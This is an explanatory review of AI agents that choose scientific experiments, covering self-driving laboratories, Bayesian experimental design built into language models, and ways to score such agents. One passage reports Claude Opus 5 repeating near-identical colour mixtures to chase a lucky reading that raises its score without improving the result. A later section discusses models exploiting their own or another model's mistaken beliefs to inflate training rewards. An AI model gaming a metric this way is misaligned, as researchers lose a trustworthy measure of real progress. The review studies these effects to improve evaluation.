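The $698 figure also comes from another laboratory's paper. Smith and colleagues didn't run a random search, an optimiser or a human expert on the same robots. The survey's formula for random search indicates why that matters. If $F(y)$ is the share of possible experiments with a result no better than $y$, the typical best result $y_n$ after $n$ random experiments satisfies

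$$F(y_n)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The best of 10 random experiments is typically in the top 7% of all possible results, the best of 100 is in the top 0.7%, and the best of 36,000 is in the top one in 52,000. If one in 52,000 of the mixtures the robots could make was better than the published recipe, a random search of the same size would have had an even chance of trying one. The true share could be far smaller, in which case GPT-5's choices were essential. Testing a few thousand random mixtures on the same plates would have given some idea of that share.

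Trials on this scale are possible because each reaction uses only 20 microlitres, with ingredients that cost about 3 cents at the published recipe's price. At four reactions per mixture, the ingredients for all 36,000 mixtures would have cost about $4,800. Early recipes probably cost more, and plates, pipette tips and machine time are extra. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories.

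The closest thing to a comparison was between two ways of choosing which of GPT-5's designs to run. In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs, and in rounds 3 and 4 the researchers picked at random from those that passed the software's checks. Costs kept falling without the scores, and some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores. GPT-5 wrote all the designs, so this comparison tests the scoring rather than GPT-5.

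There is some evidence that GPT-5 could identify promising reagents. Before it saw the paper with the $698 recipe, it suggested several of the reagents that had made that recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler forms of the building blocks of RNA. The cheap tests were a less reliable guide, because the laboratory screened mixtures in small wells but measured the final cost in larger tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest output in the wells. Measuring the wells more precisely wouldn't have fixed this, because the mixtures were reacting under different conditions.

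### Success at the first attempt

Google's laboratory work has the opposite problem, with very few trials. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents, to adapt recipes for growing single-layer semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment. This took minutes, and the researchers grew all three materials on the first attempt.

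One experiment per material is the fewest possible, but the significance of that result depends on how often ordinary recipes work the first time. If an experienced researcher succeeds at the first attempt 80% of the time, they have a 51% chance of three successes in a row without AI. If the usual rate is 20%, the chance is below 1%. In a fair comparison, a specialist would also write recipes for the same reactor, and the person running it would not know who wrote each one.

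A harder task took much more human help. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make an MXene, a type of layered material that usually requires toxic chemicals to produce. TechFeed (2026) reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback and describes the materials work as led by people. The product has a layered structure similar to the target's, but the researchers have yet to confirm how its atoms are arranged. Because people steered the work between attempts, the result is evidence of how they and the agent perform together, but it provides little evidence of how well the agent chooses experiments on its own.

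*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot scientist originally built to search for drugs. The system uses information about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies, to pick questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. People set the research priorities and judge the wider significance of the findings. Ross King, who created Eve, says that such systems could make better use of laboratory resources. Wik doesn't report the number of experiments, their cost or any comparison that would test this claim, so Eve's new discoveries show that the system works but not that it is economical.

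### One robot, two ways of choosing

A small study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory makes the missing comparison, between Claude Opus 5 and Bayesian optimisation. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target, and measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Either Opus 5 or Bayesian optimisation chose the 48 mixtures in each campaign. The prompt labelled the quantities x and y so that Opus 5 couldn't use what it knew about colour, but it could write code to analyse the results.

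| Target | Mixtures needed, Opus 5 | Mixtures needed, Bayesian optimisation | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11 | Not matched in 48 | Over 4 |

Part of the difference may come from how the two methods started. The optimiser had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while Opus 5 chose to begin with five: equal parts of everything, then each liquid by itself. That could account for seven of the 11 mixtures Opus 5 saved on each of the first two targets. Choosing a smaller and more orderly start is a skill, but the researchers could have given the optimiser the same start. Each method also ran only one campaign per target, so luck could explain some of the gap. By the end of the second campaign, the optimiser had got closer to the target than Opus 5.

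Opus 5 took 19 seconds to choose each mixture and the optimiser took 16, while the robot took about four and a half minutes to test one. The three agent campaigns cost $20.83 in model fees, or about 14 cents per mixture.

Opus 5 kept experimenting long after it had matched the targets, because every campaign had to use all 48 mixtures. Once it had attributed the remaining error to noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. In the third campaign, it ran simulations to find the best way to get one. The score was the best single reading, so this was a sensible way to raise it, but a lucky reading doesn't make the mixture any better. Stopping as soon as it matched the first target would have saved 38 mixtures and nearly three hours of robot time.

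In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), Müller, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that can recommend ending a campaign before it reaches its goal. A language model supervises Bayesian optimisation and steps in when the results need interpreting. One campaign aimed for a surface on which a droplet sits at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The agent noticed and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and brought the angle down from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing the formulation. Stopping there avoids more tests of mixtures that are unlikely to succeed, a decision an agent doesn't have to make when the number of trials is fixed.

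### Waiting for the laboratory

Replayed experiments leave out the losses from breakdowns and bad measurements. The A-Lab at Berkeley makes and tests new materials around the clock, at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt the work until a graduate student logs in from bed to fix it. Speed also doesn't guarantee correct results. In 2023 the laboratory reported dozens of new materials, and a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether they were new.

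At Ginkgo, reactions meant to run for 20 hours sometimes ran for up to 30 because the laboratory was busy. Early on, the output of identical mixtures often varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and staff changed the stock solutions, which helped bring the typical variation down to 17%. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, so the plate made no protein.

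Several reports in 2026 describe laboratory work as the bottleneck in research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, covers a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing.

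OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents autonomous laboratories as the way to remove this bottleneck. That is plausible for reactions that fit in a tiny well. But the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

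When a laboratory has a backlog, running one test delays another, and the loss from that delay counts against the test being run. Suppose the laboratory has room for only one assay. The drug assay from the earlier example would bring a net gain of 12, and a test of another compound would bring 15. Running the drug assay would leave the laboratory 3 worse off than running the other test, even though the drug assay is worth more than its price. An agent that produces many good hypotheses makes such conflicts more common, so it also has to be better at deciding which ones to test.

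## Building Bayesian experimental design into the agent

An agent with more ideas than it can test needs a way to rank its possible tests. One approach is to calculate the expected information gain (EIG) of each possible test before choosing the next one. Another is to train a model to pick informative tests without the calculation. Both approaches depend on the probabilities used to calculate the EIG, which researchers have also tried to improve through training.

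### Calculating before every question

In BED-LLM, a method by Choudhury and colleagues, a language model supplies every input to the calculation. When playing Twenty Questions, the model lists targets that fit the answers so far, proposes questions, and estimates how likely each question is to get a "yes" for each target. Software uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain (EIG), then asks the question with the highest EIG.

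We can return to the earlier example of a famous man born in the twentieth century. The five names below come from the researchers' example, but the probabilities are made up for illustration.

| | "Is this person European?" | "Is this person an artist?" |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 0 | 0 |
| Steve Irwin | 0 | 0 |
| Hugh Laurie | 1 | 0.5 |
| Banksy | 0.9 | 1 |
| Elvis Presley | 0 | 0.5 |
| *Average chance of "yes"* | *0.38* | *0.40* |
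| *Uncertainty about the answer (bits)* | *0.96* | *0.97* |
| *Average noise (bits)* | *0.09* | *0.40* |
| *EIG (bits)* | *0.86* | *0.57* |

The artist question splits the names slightly more evenly, but people may disagree about whether an actor or a singer counts as an artist. That noise makes the answer less informative, as it did for the earlier question about thrash and death metal, so BED-LLM asks whether the person is European.

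If the answer is "yes", the software drops Obama, Irwin and Presley. The model then proposes new names, and the software keeps only those that fit every answer so far. BED-LLM gives all the remaining names equal weight and repeats the process. When only one name is left, BED-LLM guesses it, and a wrong guess uses up a question.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The table gives the average success rate over all 18 combinations of model and category.

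| Who chooses the question | Unfiltered beliefs | Filtered beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 30% | 39% |
| The EIG calculation | 27% | 71% |

(In the top left cell, the model writes a single question instead of choosing from a list.) The filter and the calculation helped little separately but a lot together. Without the filter, choosing by EIG did slightly worse than having the model write a single question. The unfiltered beliefs often contradicted earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the target was male but still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Removing the noise term also lowered BED-LLM's success rate to 58%.

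The benefit was smaller when the target was harder to identify. In a second test, the model asked simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films, then recommended ten films. Recommendations made with BED-LLM got somewhat higher ratings than those the model made alone. Leaving out the noise term removed this advantage.

### Training a model to ask better questions

BED-LLM repeats its calculation at every turn. Hartmann and colleagues found that BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game as the model alone. Their method, ASIG, does the calculation only during training, as deep adaptive design does for conventional experiments.

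From the same point in a game, the model generates eight possible continuations. Each gets a reward, and training makes the choices in the above-average ones more likely. (This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.) With the settings used in the second half of training, the reward is

$$R = \mathrm{EIG}(x_1) + \frac{r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3}{2.71}$$

where $x_1$ is the next question, and $r_k$ is 5 if the $k$th question correctly names the target and −1 otherwise. The method can add up EIG over several turns, but in these experiments it counted EIG only for the first question. A correct guess on the third question makes the second term 0.79, compared with −1 for no correct guess. The difference of 1.79 is well above the most that a question can earn for information, which is one bit. The first half of training left out EIG altogether, because the model rarely made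 specific guesses at first. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding information.

Hartmann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, then tested them on animals and plants, which were not among those categories.

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
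| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The smaller model improved most, partly because it learned to make specific guesses earlier. The larger model's guessing habits hardly changed. BED-LLM made the larger model worse at guessing animals, although Choudhury and colleagues found no such drop in any of their 18 combinations. Hartmann and colleagues used a different implementation, so the benefit of BED-LLM may depend on details such as how many candidates the model generates.

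Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) made two important changes in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. First, their model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, reasons before each question, and training rewards the reasoning along with the question. Second, the probabilities used to calculate the reward come from outside the model. The researchers fixed a list of 200 animals with equal prior probabilities, and GPT-5 estimated the chance of a "yes", "no" or "maybe" answer for each animal. The trained model can choose questions without the list or GPT-5.

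After training only on animals, the model solved more games than its untrained version in all four categories tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. It solved 43.3% of the animal games and 40.7% of the plant games. Plants are the better test of whether the skill transfers, because the test animals, though never targets in training, were on the list used to calculate the reward. In the untrained model, reasoning lowered the success rate in every category.

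The trained model also beat BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game instead of 2,376. BED-LLM took at least two minutes per question, which would be far too slow for a conversation but would hardly matter in a laboratory where each test takes a day.

### From guessing games to medical cases

Both groups also used MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient about a multiple-choice medical problem. Hartmann and colleagues tested the models they had trained on Twenty Questions, with no medical training. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. The models could also decide when to stop asking questions. After training, the smaller one committed to a wrong answer less often (33.4% of cases, down from 36.1%), but the larger one did so slightly more often.

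Kriz and colleagues got a larger improvement, but they trained a separate model on Twenty Questions games about diseases. It asked five questions per case, and GPT-5 then gave the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties that the training hadn't covered. That is four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92, so chance could explain much of the gain. GPT-5's average probability for the correct diagnosis also rose in both groups. The experiment supports the idea that training on a medical guessing game helps with medical cases, but the model trained on animals wasn't tested on these cases.

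### Does looking ahead help?

Kriz and colleagues' reward can cover more than one question:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{EIG}(x_{t+k})$$

With $K = 1$, the next question's score includes only the information from that question. With $K = 2$ or 3, it also includes the information from later questions, discounted by $\gamma$ at each step.

To see whether a model could learn to plan this way, they used an artificial diagnosis problem with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four of the tests form three blocks of eight, and only one block is useful for each patient. The remaining test identifies the useful block but gives no information about the disease, so its EIG is zero and a myopic agent has no reason to run it.

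| Tests run | Correct diagnoses, $K = 1$ | Correct diagnoses, $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model trained with $K = 2$ learned to start with the test that identifies the block. It was slightly behind after one test but far ahead after five, though each figure comes from a single training run of a very small model.

In Twenty Questions, the benefit almost disappeared. Over three questions, the model trained with $K = 2$ gained only 0.012 nats more per question than the one trained with $K = 1$, which averaged about 0.33 in full games. The $K = 3$ model gained 0.008 more. This is unsurprising, because the agent can ask almost any question at any time. If it can always split the remaining animals fairly evenly, it has little need to prepare for later questions.

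Slightly better results than these models achieved may be possible. Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 propose four questions at various points in the animal game and simulated what would follow each one. Choosing the question with the best result over three turns left 18.0 animals on average, compared with 20.3 for the question with the highest immediate EIG. However, they seem to have used the same simulations to choose the question and to measure its success, which would exaggerate the benefit.

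### Better beliefs for biology experiments

A famous person either fits an answer or doesn't, but scientific evidence is often weak or only indirectly relevant. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained a model called Ibis0 to judge such evidence, then used it to choose experiments. Their benchmark has three parts, each built from published data:

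- **Tahoe:** whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- **DepMap:** whether a line of cancer cells depends on a particular gene.
- **GWAS:** whether a genetic variant is associated with a human trait in a stated direction.

Each part has 32,000 training hypotheses. Direct experiments support half of the benchmark's hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, such as the same drug tested on different cells, but not the direct experiment's result. It then estimates the probability $p$ that the hypothesis is true.

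One way to train such a model is to penalise it by $(p - \theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 otherwise. If hypotheses like this one are true a fraction $q$ of the time, the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The model therefore does best by reporting the true frequency, without exaggerating or hedging. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25, known as the Brier score. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both worse than this constant answer. They could often tell which of two hypotheses was more likely, but their probabilities were generally too low. The best version of Ibis0 scored 0.177. It outputs a probability directly, without writing any text, and learned from a related penalty based on logarithms.

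To choose experiments, Igoe and colleagues trained a second model on 180,000 real results. It takes an experiment and writes a plausible result for each case, one where the experiment finds the effect it looks for and one where it doesn't. Ibis0 then estimates how each result would change its belief in the main hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx H_b(p) - q_x\,H_b(p^+) - (1-q_x)\,H_b(p^-)$$

Here $q_x$ is the chance that experiment $x$ finds its effect, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the beliefs after the two possible results.

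The test used 512 new hypotheses from each part of the benchmark, with 16 possible experiments for each.

| How the agent picks its first experiment | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| EIG with simulated results | 0.155 |
| EIG with real results from the training data | 0.131 |
| Best model asked to choose directly | 0.062 |
| Random choice | 0.023 |

EIG with simulated results gained 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model. The advantage came from calculating EIG, since a version of Ibis0 that had to choose an experiment directly did no better than the other prompted models. The advantage was largest on GWAS and DepMap, but on Tahoe the best EIG method and the best prompted model were statistically tied.

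The advantage also nearly disappeared on a measure closer to what a scientist wants, the probability that Ibis0 assigns to the correct conclusion. On this measure, choosing by EIG needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Opus 5 to choose. The comparison treats all experiments as equally expensive and leaves out the cost of computing. The EIG method needs five model calls per candidate, or about 80 to choose among 16 experiments.

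### Confident choices from wrong beliefs

An EIG calculation can't reveal that its probabilities are wrong. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and most of the suggestions were the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. If half of them were van Gogh, the question "Is it Vincent van Gogh?" would have an EIG of one bit under the model's probabilities. If the real chance were 1%, the correct figure would be only 0.08 bits. BED-LLM reduces this problem by asking for varied lists and weighting each name equally, but a person who never appears on a list still gets no weight.

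Training can make a gap like this permanent. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on 100 varied animals and another with a reward based on 100 mammals, and told both that the target could be any animal. Asking "Is it a mammal?" earned the second model almost no reward in training, although it is an excellent question when the target can be any animal. The second model solved only 16.7% of the test games, compared with 41.3% for the first, and did worse than the first even when the target was a mammal.

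Ibis0 has a similar limit. When Igoe and colleagues trained it on two parts of the benchmark and tested it on the third, it scored 0.234 on DepMap, 0.254 on Tahoe and 0.299 on GWAS. The last two are worse than always answering 50%. Training on other kinds of biology made its probabilities more realistic in general, but didn't help it tell true hypotheses from false ones in an unfamiliar area. An agent working on a new kind of problem would have the same difficulty, which would make its EIG estimates less accurate.

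Inconsistent beliefs can also give a worthless experiment a positive EIG. A proper Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the possible later ones, but a language model's may not. If a model would move from 0.5 to 0.9 after either result of an experiment, the formula gives an EIG of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The experiment is worthless, though, because the model ends up with the same belief whichever result it gets. Igoe and colleagues found a related inconsistency in their models, whose final beliefs depended on the order in which they received the same evidence.

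### When a model grades itself

In ASIG, the same model asks the questions and supplies the beliefs used to calculate its EIG reward. Kriz and colleagues point out that each training step can therefore change both the questions and the standard for judging them. GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly push the model towards beliefs that would raise the reward. But it does favour questions whose EIG is overestimated because the model's beliefs are wrong. If the model wrongly classes half the animals on its list as nocturnal, asking whether the target is nocturnal earns nearly one bit in training, however little it helps in the game. The reward for correct guesses limits the damage, because it depends on a separate model that is given the target.

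When Kriz and colleagues trained ASIG without reasoning or the reward for correct guesses, it did no better than the untrained model. Their own method, also without reasoning, improved at the animal game. The main difference was that its reward used beliefs from outside the model, which suggests that the model's own beliefs were a poor guide. This comparison doesn't show that ASIG learned to inflate its own reward. Using outside beliefs is also risky, because a model trained on GPT-5's probabilities can learn to exploit GPT-5's mistakes.

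The biology test has a related problem, because Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 both to choose the experiments and to measure how much information they provided. Scoring every method with the same measure makes the comparison consistent, but it favours the method that directly optimises that measure. Ibis0 also updates too strongly on evidence. In the version used here, probabilities shifted about 2.4 times as much in log-odds as the outcomes justified, so the reported information gain, in bits, partly reflects unjustified confidence.

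A score that also depends on whether the hypothesis is true would expose this. Suppose a test moves an agent's belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 90%. The agent's uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits whether or not the hypothesis is true. Under a logarithmic score, the agent gains $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits if it is true and loses 2.32 bits if it is false.

| How often such hypotheses are true | Fall in uncertainty (bits) | Average gain in score (bits) |
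|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.53 | −0.10 |

The two measures agree only when the agent's confidence is justified. If such hypotheses are true only 70% of the time, the test has made the agent's beliefs worse, even though the agent still appears to have gained half a bit of information.

Kriz and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, based on how much each answer raised the probability of the actual target. This reward is noisier than EIG because it depends on a single target and a single answer. The model trained on it solved 34.0% of the animal games, compared with 43.3% for the model trained on EIG, but it did better on celebrities (23.3% against 17.3%). Such a reward also requires knowing the truth, which is possible in a game or a replay of finished experiments. In new research, the truth may become known only after the agent has spent its budget.

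## How the ways of scoring compare

The benchmarks described so far score agents against different standards. Some use problems small enough that the best strategy can be computed. Others compare the agent with a strategy, a program or a person that may be far from the best.

| Reference | Example | What the scorer must know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | Box game | Every probability and payoff | Any problem too large to solve |
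| Information ceiling | Battleship | Every possible state of the world, and how noisy the answers are | Whether the agent can use the answer |
| Best affordable design | Ablation studies | Prices, and the odds of each result | Payoffs and later experiments |
| Priced competent strategy | Causal Discovery Bench | The noise and the smallest effect worth finding | Cheaper methods that the designers didn't price |
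| Scripted trace | EcoAgent-Bench | Which tool leads to the answer | What the model already knows |
| Classical algorithm | Gene screens, colour mixing | How to set the algorithm up well | How far both methods are from the best |
| Human expert | TasteVal | Only how to score the final result | Which choices were good |

A scorer can judge a choice before its result arrives by comparing it with an exact optimum, an information ceiling or the best design within budget. When the reference is an algorithm or an expert, the scorer can only compare results. That makes these references usable in real research, but a good result may come from one excellent experiment or many mediocre ones. MaD Physics has no reference policy. It measures prediction error, so its scores don't show how much better an agent could have done with the same budget.

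### One choice, three scores

Suppose an agent can buy one of three tests before it makes a decision. Each test's price and the improvement it brings are in the same units of money.

| Test | Information (bits) | Price | Improvement in the decision | Score on information | Score on information per unit of cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | 12 | 100% | 25% | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 56% | 62.5% | 0 |
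| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% | 100% | 8.5 |

B is the right choice because it is worth 9 after subtracting its cost, compared with 3 for A and 0.5 for C. Yet an agent that picks B scores only 56% on information gained (0.5 of a possible 0.9 bits) and 62.5% on information per unit of cost (0.25 bits, when C would have given 0.4). An agent that maximises information per unit of cost picks C, which is worth 8.5 less than B and only 0.5 more than buying nothing.

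But regret depends on prices, which benchmark designers often have to make up. If A cost half as much and B twice as much, A would be worth 7.5 after its price and B 7. An agent that still picked B would have a regret of 0.5, but its score for matching the best choice would drop from 100% to zero. Wu and colleagues' check on EcoAgent-Bench with altered prices covers only part of this problem. They checked which route is cheaper, but not how much an answer is worth, which also affects whether the more expensive route is worth taking.

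### Two coins

All of these scores treat a test as if it were the last one. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) gives a simple example where that fails. Someone tosses two fair coins, and the agent has to say whether they match. Seeing either coin alone leaves the probability of a match at 50%, so it provides no information about the answer, but seeing both coins reveals the answer.

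Suppose a right answer scores 10 and each look subtracts 1. Guessing is worth 5 and looking at both coins is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent should look at both. A one-step reference values the first look at 0 and ranks guessing at once as the best move. It therefore assigns a regret of 0 to an agent that guesses, when the true regret is 3, and a regret of 1 to an agent that correctly looks at the first coin.

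Real experiments can have the same structure. A chemist may learn very little from a treated sample without an untreated one to compare it with, and the untreated one is no use alone either. Looking two steps ahead solves the two-coin problem, but it doesn't work in general. If the question is whether three coins show an even number of heads, the agent learns nothing from seeing only two of them.

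### When looking one step ahead is good enough

One-step references are so much easier to compute that it is worth knowing when to trust them. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition that makes them safe. Let $\Delta(t \mid \psi)$ be the expected benefit of running test $t$ after seeing the results $\psi$. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(t \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(t \mid \psi')$$

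whenever $\psi'$ contains all the results in $\psi$ and possibly more. In words, a test never becomes more useful because of what the agent has learned since. Placing sensors that may fail is an example. Each new sensor covers less new ground as the area fills up, whichever of the earlier ones turn out to work.

If this condition holds and no test has a negative expected benefit, an agent that always takes the test with the largest immediate benefit gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best policy would get from the same number of tests. The general form of the guarantee is

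$$\text{greedy with } \ell \text{ tests} \;\ge\; \big(1 - e^{-\ell/(\alpha k)}\big) \times \text{best policy with } k \text{ tests}$$

where $\alpha$ allows for mistakes. An agent with $\alpha = 2$ always picks a test at least half as good as the best one available. With $\alpha = 1$ and twice as many tests as the best policy, the greedy agent is sure of 86%. With $\alpha = 2$ and an equal number, it is sure of only 39%. The guarantee extends to tests with different prices if the agent picks by benefit per unit of cost.

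The same formula also applies when the agent's beliefs are wrong. If the agent's probability for every state of the world is between 0.7 and 1.4 times the true one, $\alpha$ is at most 1.4/0.7 = 2. If the agent assigns zero probability to the truth, as BED-LLM does with a name that never appears on its list, the formula gives no guarantee.

The condition also helps a scorer who can't compute the best policy. When it holds, no plan with $k$ tests left can add more than $k$ times the largest one-step benefit, which gives an upper bound on the optimum. The bound fails for the coins, which don't meet the condition. No single look provides any information, so the bound for two looks would be zero bits, but two looks provide one bit.

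Information gain isn't always adaptively submodular. Krause and Guestrin prove that it has diminishing returns on average when the results are independent of one another given the truth. The coins don't meet this condition, because if they match, either one determines the other. Repeated runs of the drug assay do meet it. At a probability of 0.3, one run has an expected information gain of 0.24 bits, and a second run adds 0.16 on average. But adaptive submodularity requires the benefit to shrink after every possible result, not just on average. After a positive result, the probability is 0.63 and the second run has an expected gain of 0.26 bits, more than the first run's 0.24.

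The value of information in money may not have diminishing returns, even where information gain does on average. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains that this happens because an agent may need several observations before it changes its action. In the drug example, one more run after a negative result is worth nothing, but two more are together worth about 4.4 before subtracting their price.

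### A score that gives credit for the first coin

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that choosing each test for its immediate gain can do much worse than the best policy. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations, each with its own test, and the agent only needs to know whether the last one is true, so one test is enough. A rule that tries to eliminate as many explanations as possible rates all 1,000 tests equally and may need about 500. Scoring tests by how much information they give about the agent's actual question fixes this case, but with $n$ explanations, greedy information gain can still cost on the order of $n/\log n$ times as much as the best policy in other cases.

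Their alternative links every pair of possible states that call for different answers, and scores a test by the links it is expected to break. A link breaks when either of its states is ruled out, and it counts in proportion to the product of the two states' probabilities. For the coins, each of the two matching states (two heads and two tails) has a link to each of the two non-matching ones (heads–tails and tails–heads), which makes four links. If the first coin shows heads, the agent can rule out two tails and tails–heads, which leaves only the link between two heads and heads–tails. The first look therefore breaks three of the four links and the second breaks the last, so the agent gets most of the credit for the first look.

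This score is adaptive submodular, and an agent that follows it has an expected cost at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times that of the best policy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely state. With 1,000 equally likely states that factor is nearly 15, which is too loose to make the policy a demanding reference. The guarantee also assumes that the agent must settle the question completely, so it leaves out the decision to stop and guess. A fast approximation of the method usually did better than both information gain and the value of information in experiments on telling apart economic theories of how people choose between gambles. *ReCAP* (2026) still relies on adaptive submodularity to choose diagnostic tests.

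### Bad beliefs or bad choices?

An agent can choose badly because its probabilities are wrong or because it can't work out what to do with them. Scoring it twice separates these causes. The scorer asks the agent for its probabilities before it acts, calculates its regret as if they were true, and then repeats the calculation with the reference's probabilities.

In the earlier example, an agent gives a compound a 0.3 chance of being active when the true chance is 0.1, and the 80% assay is priced at 5.

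| What the agent does | Regret by its own beliefs | Regret by the reference's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the assay and follows the result | 0 | 6 |
| Drops the compound untested | 12 | 0 |
| Develops the compound untested | 17 | 35 |

The agent that buys the assay reasons correctly from a wrong prior, so correcting the prior would fix its choice. The agent that drops the compound looks perfect when judged by the reference's beliefs, but only because its two mistakes cancel out. The agent that develops the compound untested loses 35. It would have lost 6 if it had reasoned soundly from the same wrong prior, so the prior accounts for 6 of the loss and the choice accounts for the other 29.

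The method needs probabilities that reflect what the agent believes, and a language model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it acts. The scorer can instead give the agent the correct odds and see what errors remain, as Ding and colleagues did in the box game. Supplying the odds raised the share of games that matched the best policy by 9 percentage points with thinking off and by 71 with thinking on. Correct odds helped little when the model couldn't reason with them, so the two kinds of error don't simply add up, and no set percentage of the failures can be attributed to beliefs alone.

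Scorers can isolate other steps in the same way. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made experimental data, its typical error in estimating an effect was 0.11. The error rose to 0.32 when the model had to design the experiments itself, even counting only the causes it had identified correctly. With EcoAgent-Bench's logs, scorers can make a simpler division between three failures: choosing the wrong kind of tool, choosing a workable one but still answering wrongly, and answering correctly after overspending. These failures need different remedies; for example, better search results can't help an agent that never searches.

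### How much luck is in the score?

An agent that buys the drug assay for 5 and follows the result gains 12 on average when its odds are right. It ends up 95 ahead in 24% of cases, 55 behind in 14% and 5 behind in the rest, so the standard deviation is about 50, four times the average gain. A scorer who looked only at outcomes would need about 130 compounds to show reliably that this policy beats dropping every compound untested, according to the power formula used for causal experiments. A scorer who knows the odds can calculate that advantage from a single choice.

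Luck can also affect a score through the reference the agent is compared with, so a fair reference uses only information the agent could have had. In Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, the researchers drew each file's format at random, with odds that depended on the file's name. Even the best guess from the name gets a feature of the format right only about 67% of the time. A reference given the true format would never run a test, so a perfect agent would look wasteful by comparison.

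When the odds are unknown, the scorer has to repeat experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 TasteVal experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance. But the main source of uncertainty in TasteVal's results is the small number of tasks, and repeats can't make up for that.

### Free thinking

None of the main scores in the table of references includes the full cost of the agent's thinking. EcoAgent-Bench comes closest, because it charges for using a stronger model on some questions. In the three-test example, an agent that spent 10 on computing before picking B would end up 1 worse off than if it had done nothing, but its regret would still be zero.

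Leaving model calls out of the score can change which method looks best. On the ablation studies, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61% when it wrote its design in one go and 70% when it wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it. The second method needs two calls to the model, but Arxidin and colleagues didn't count them against its score. DeepSeek gained nothing from the extra call.

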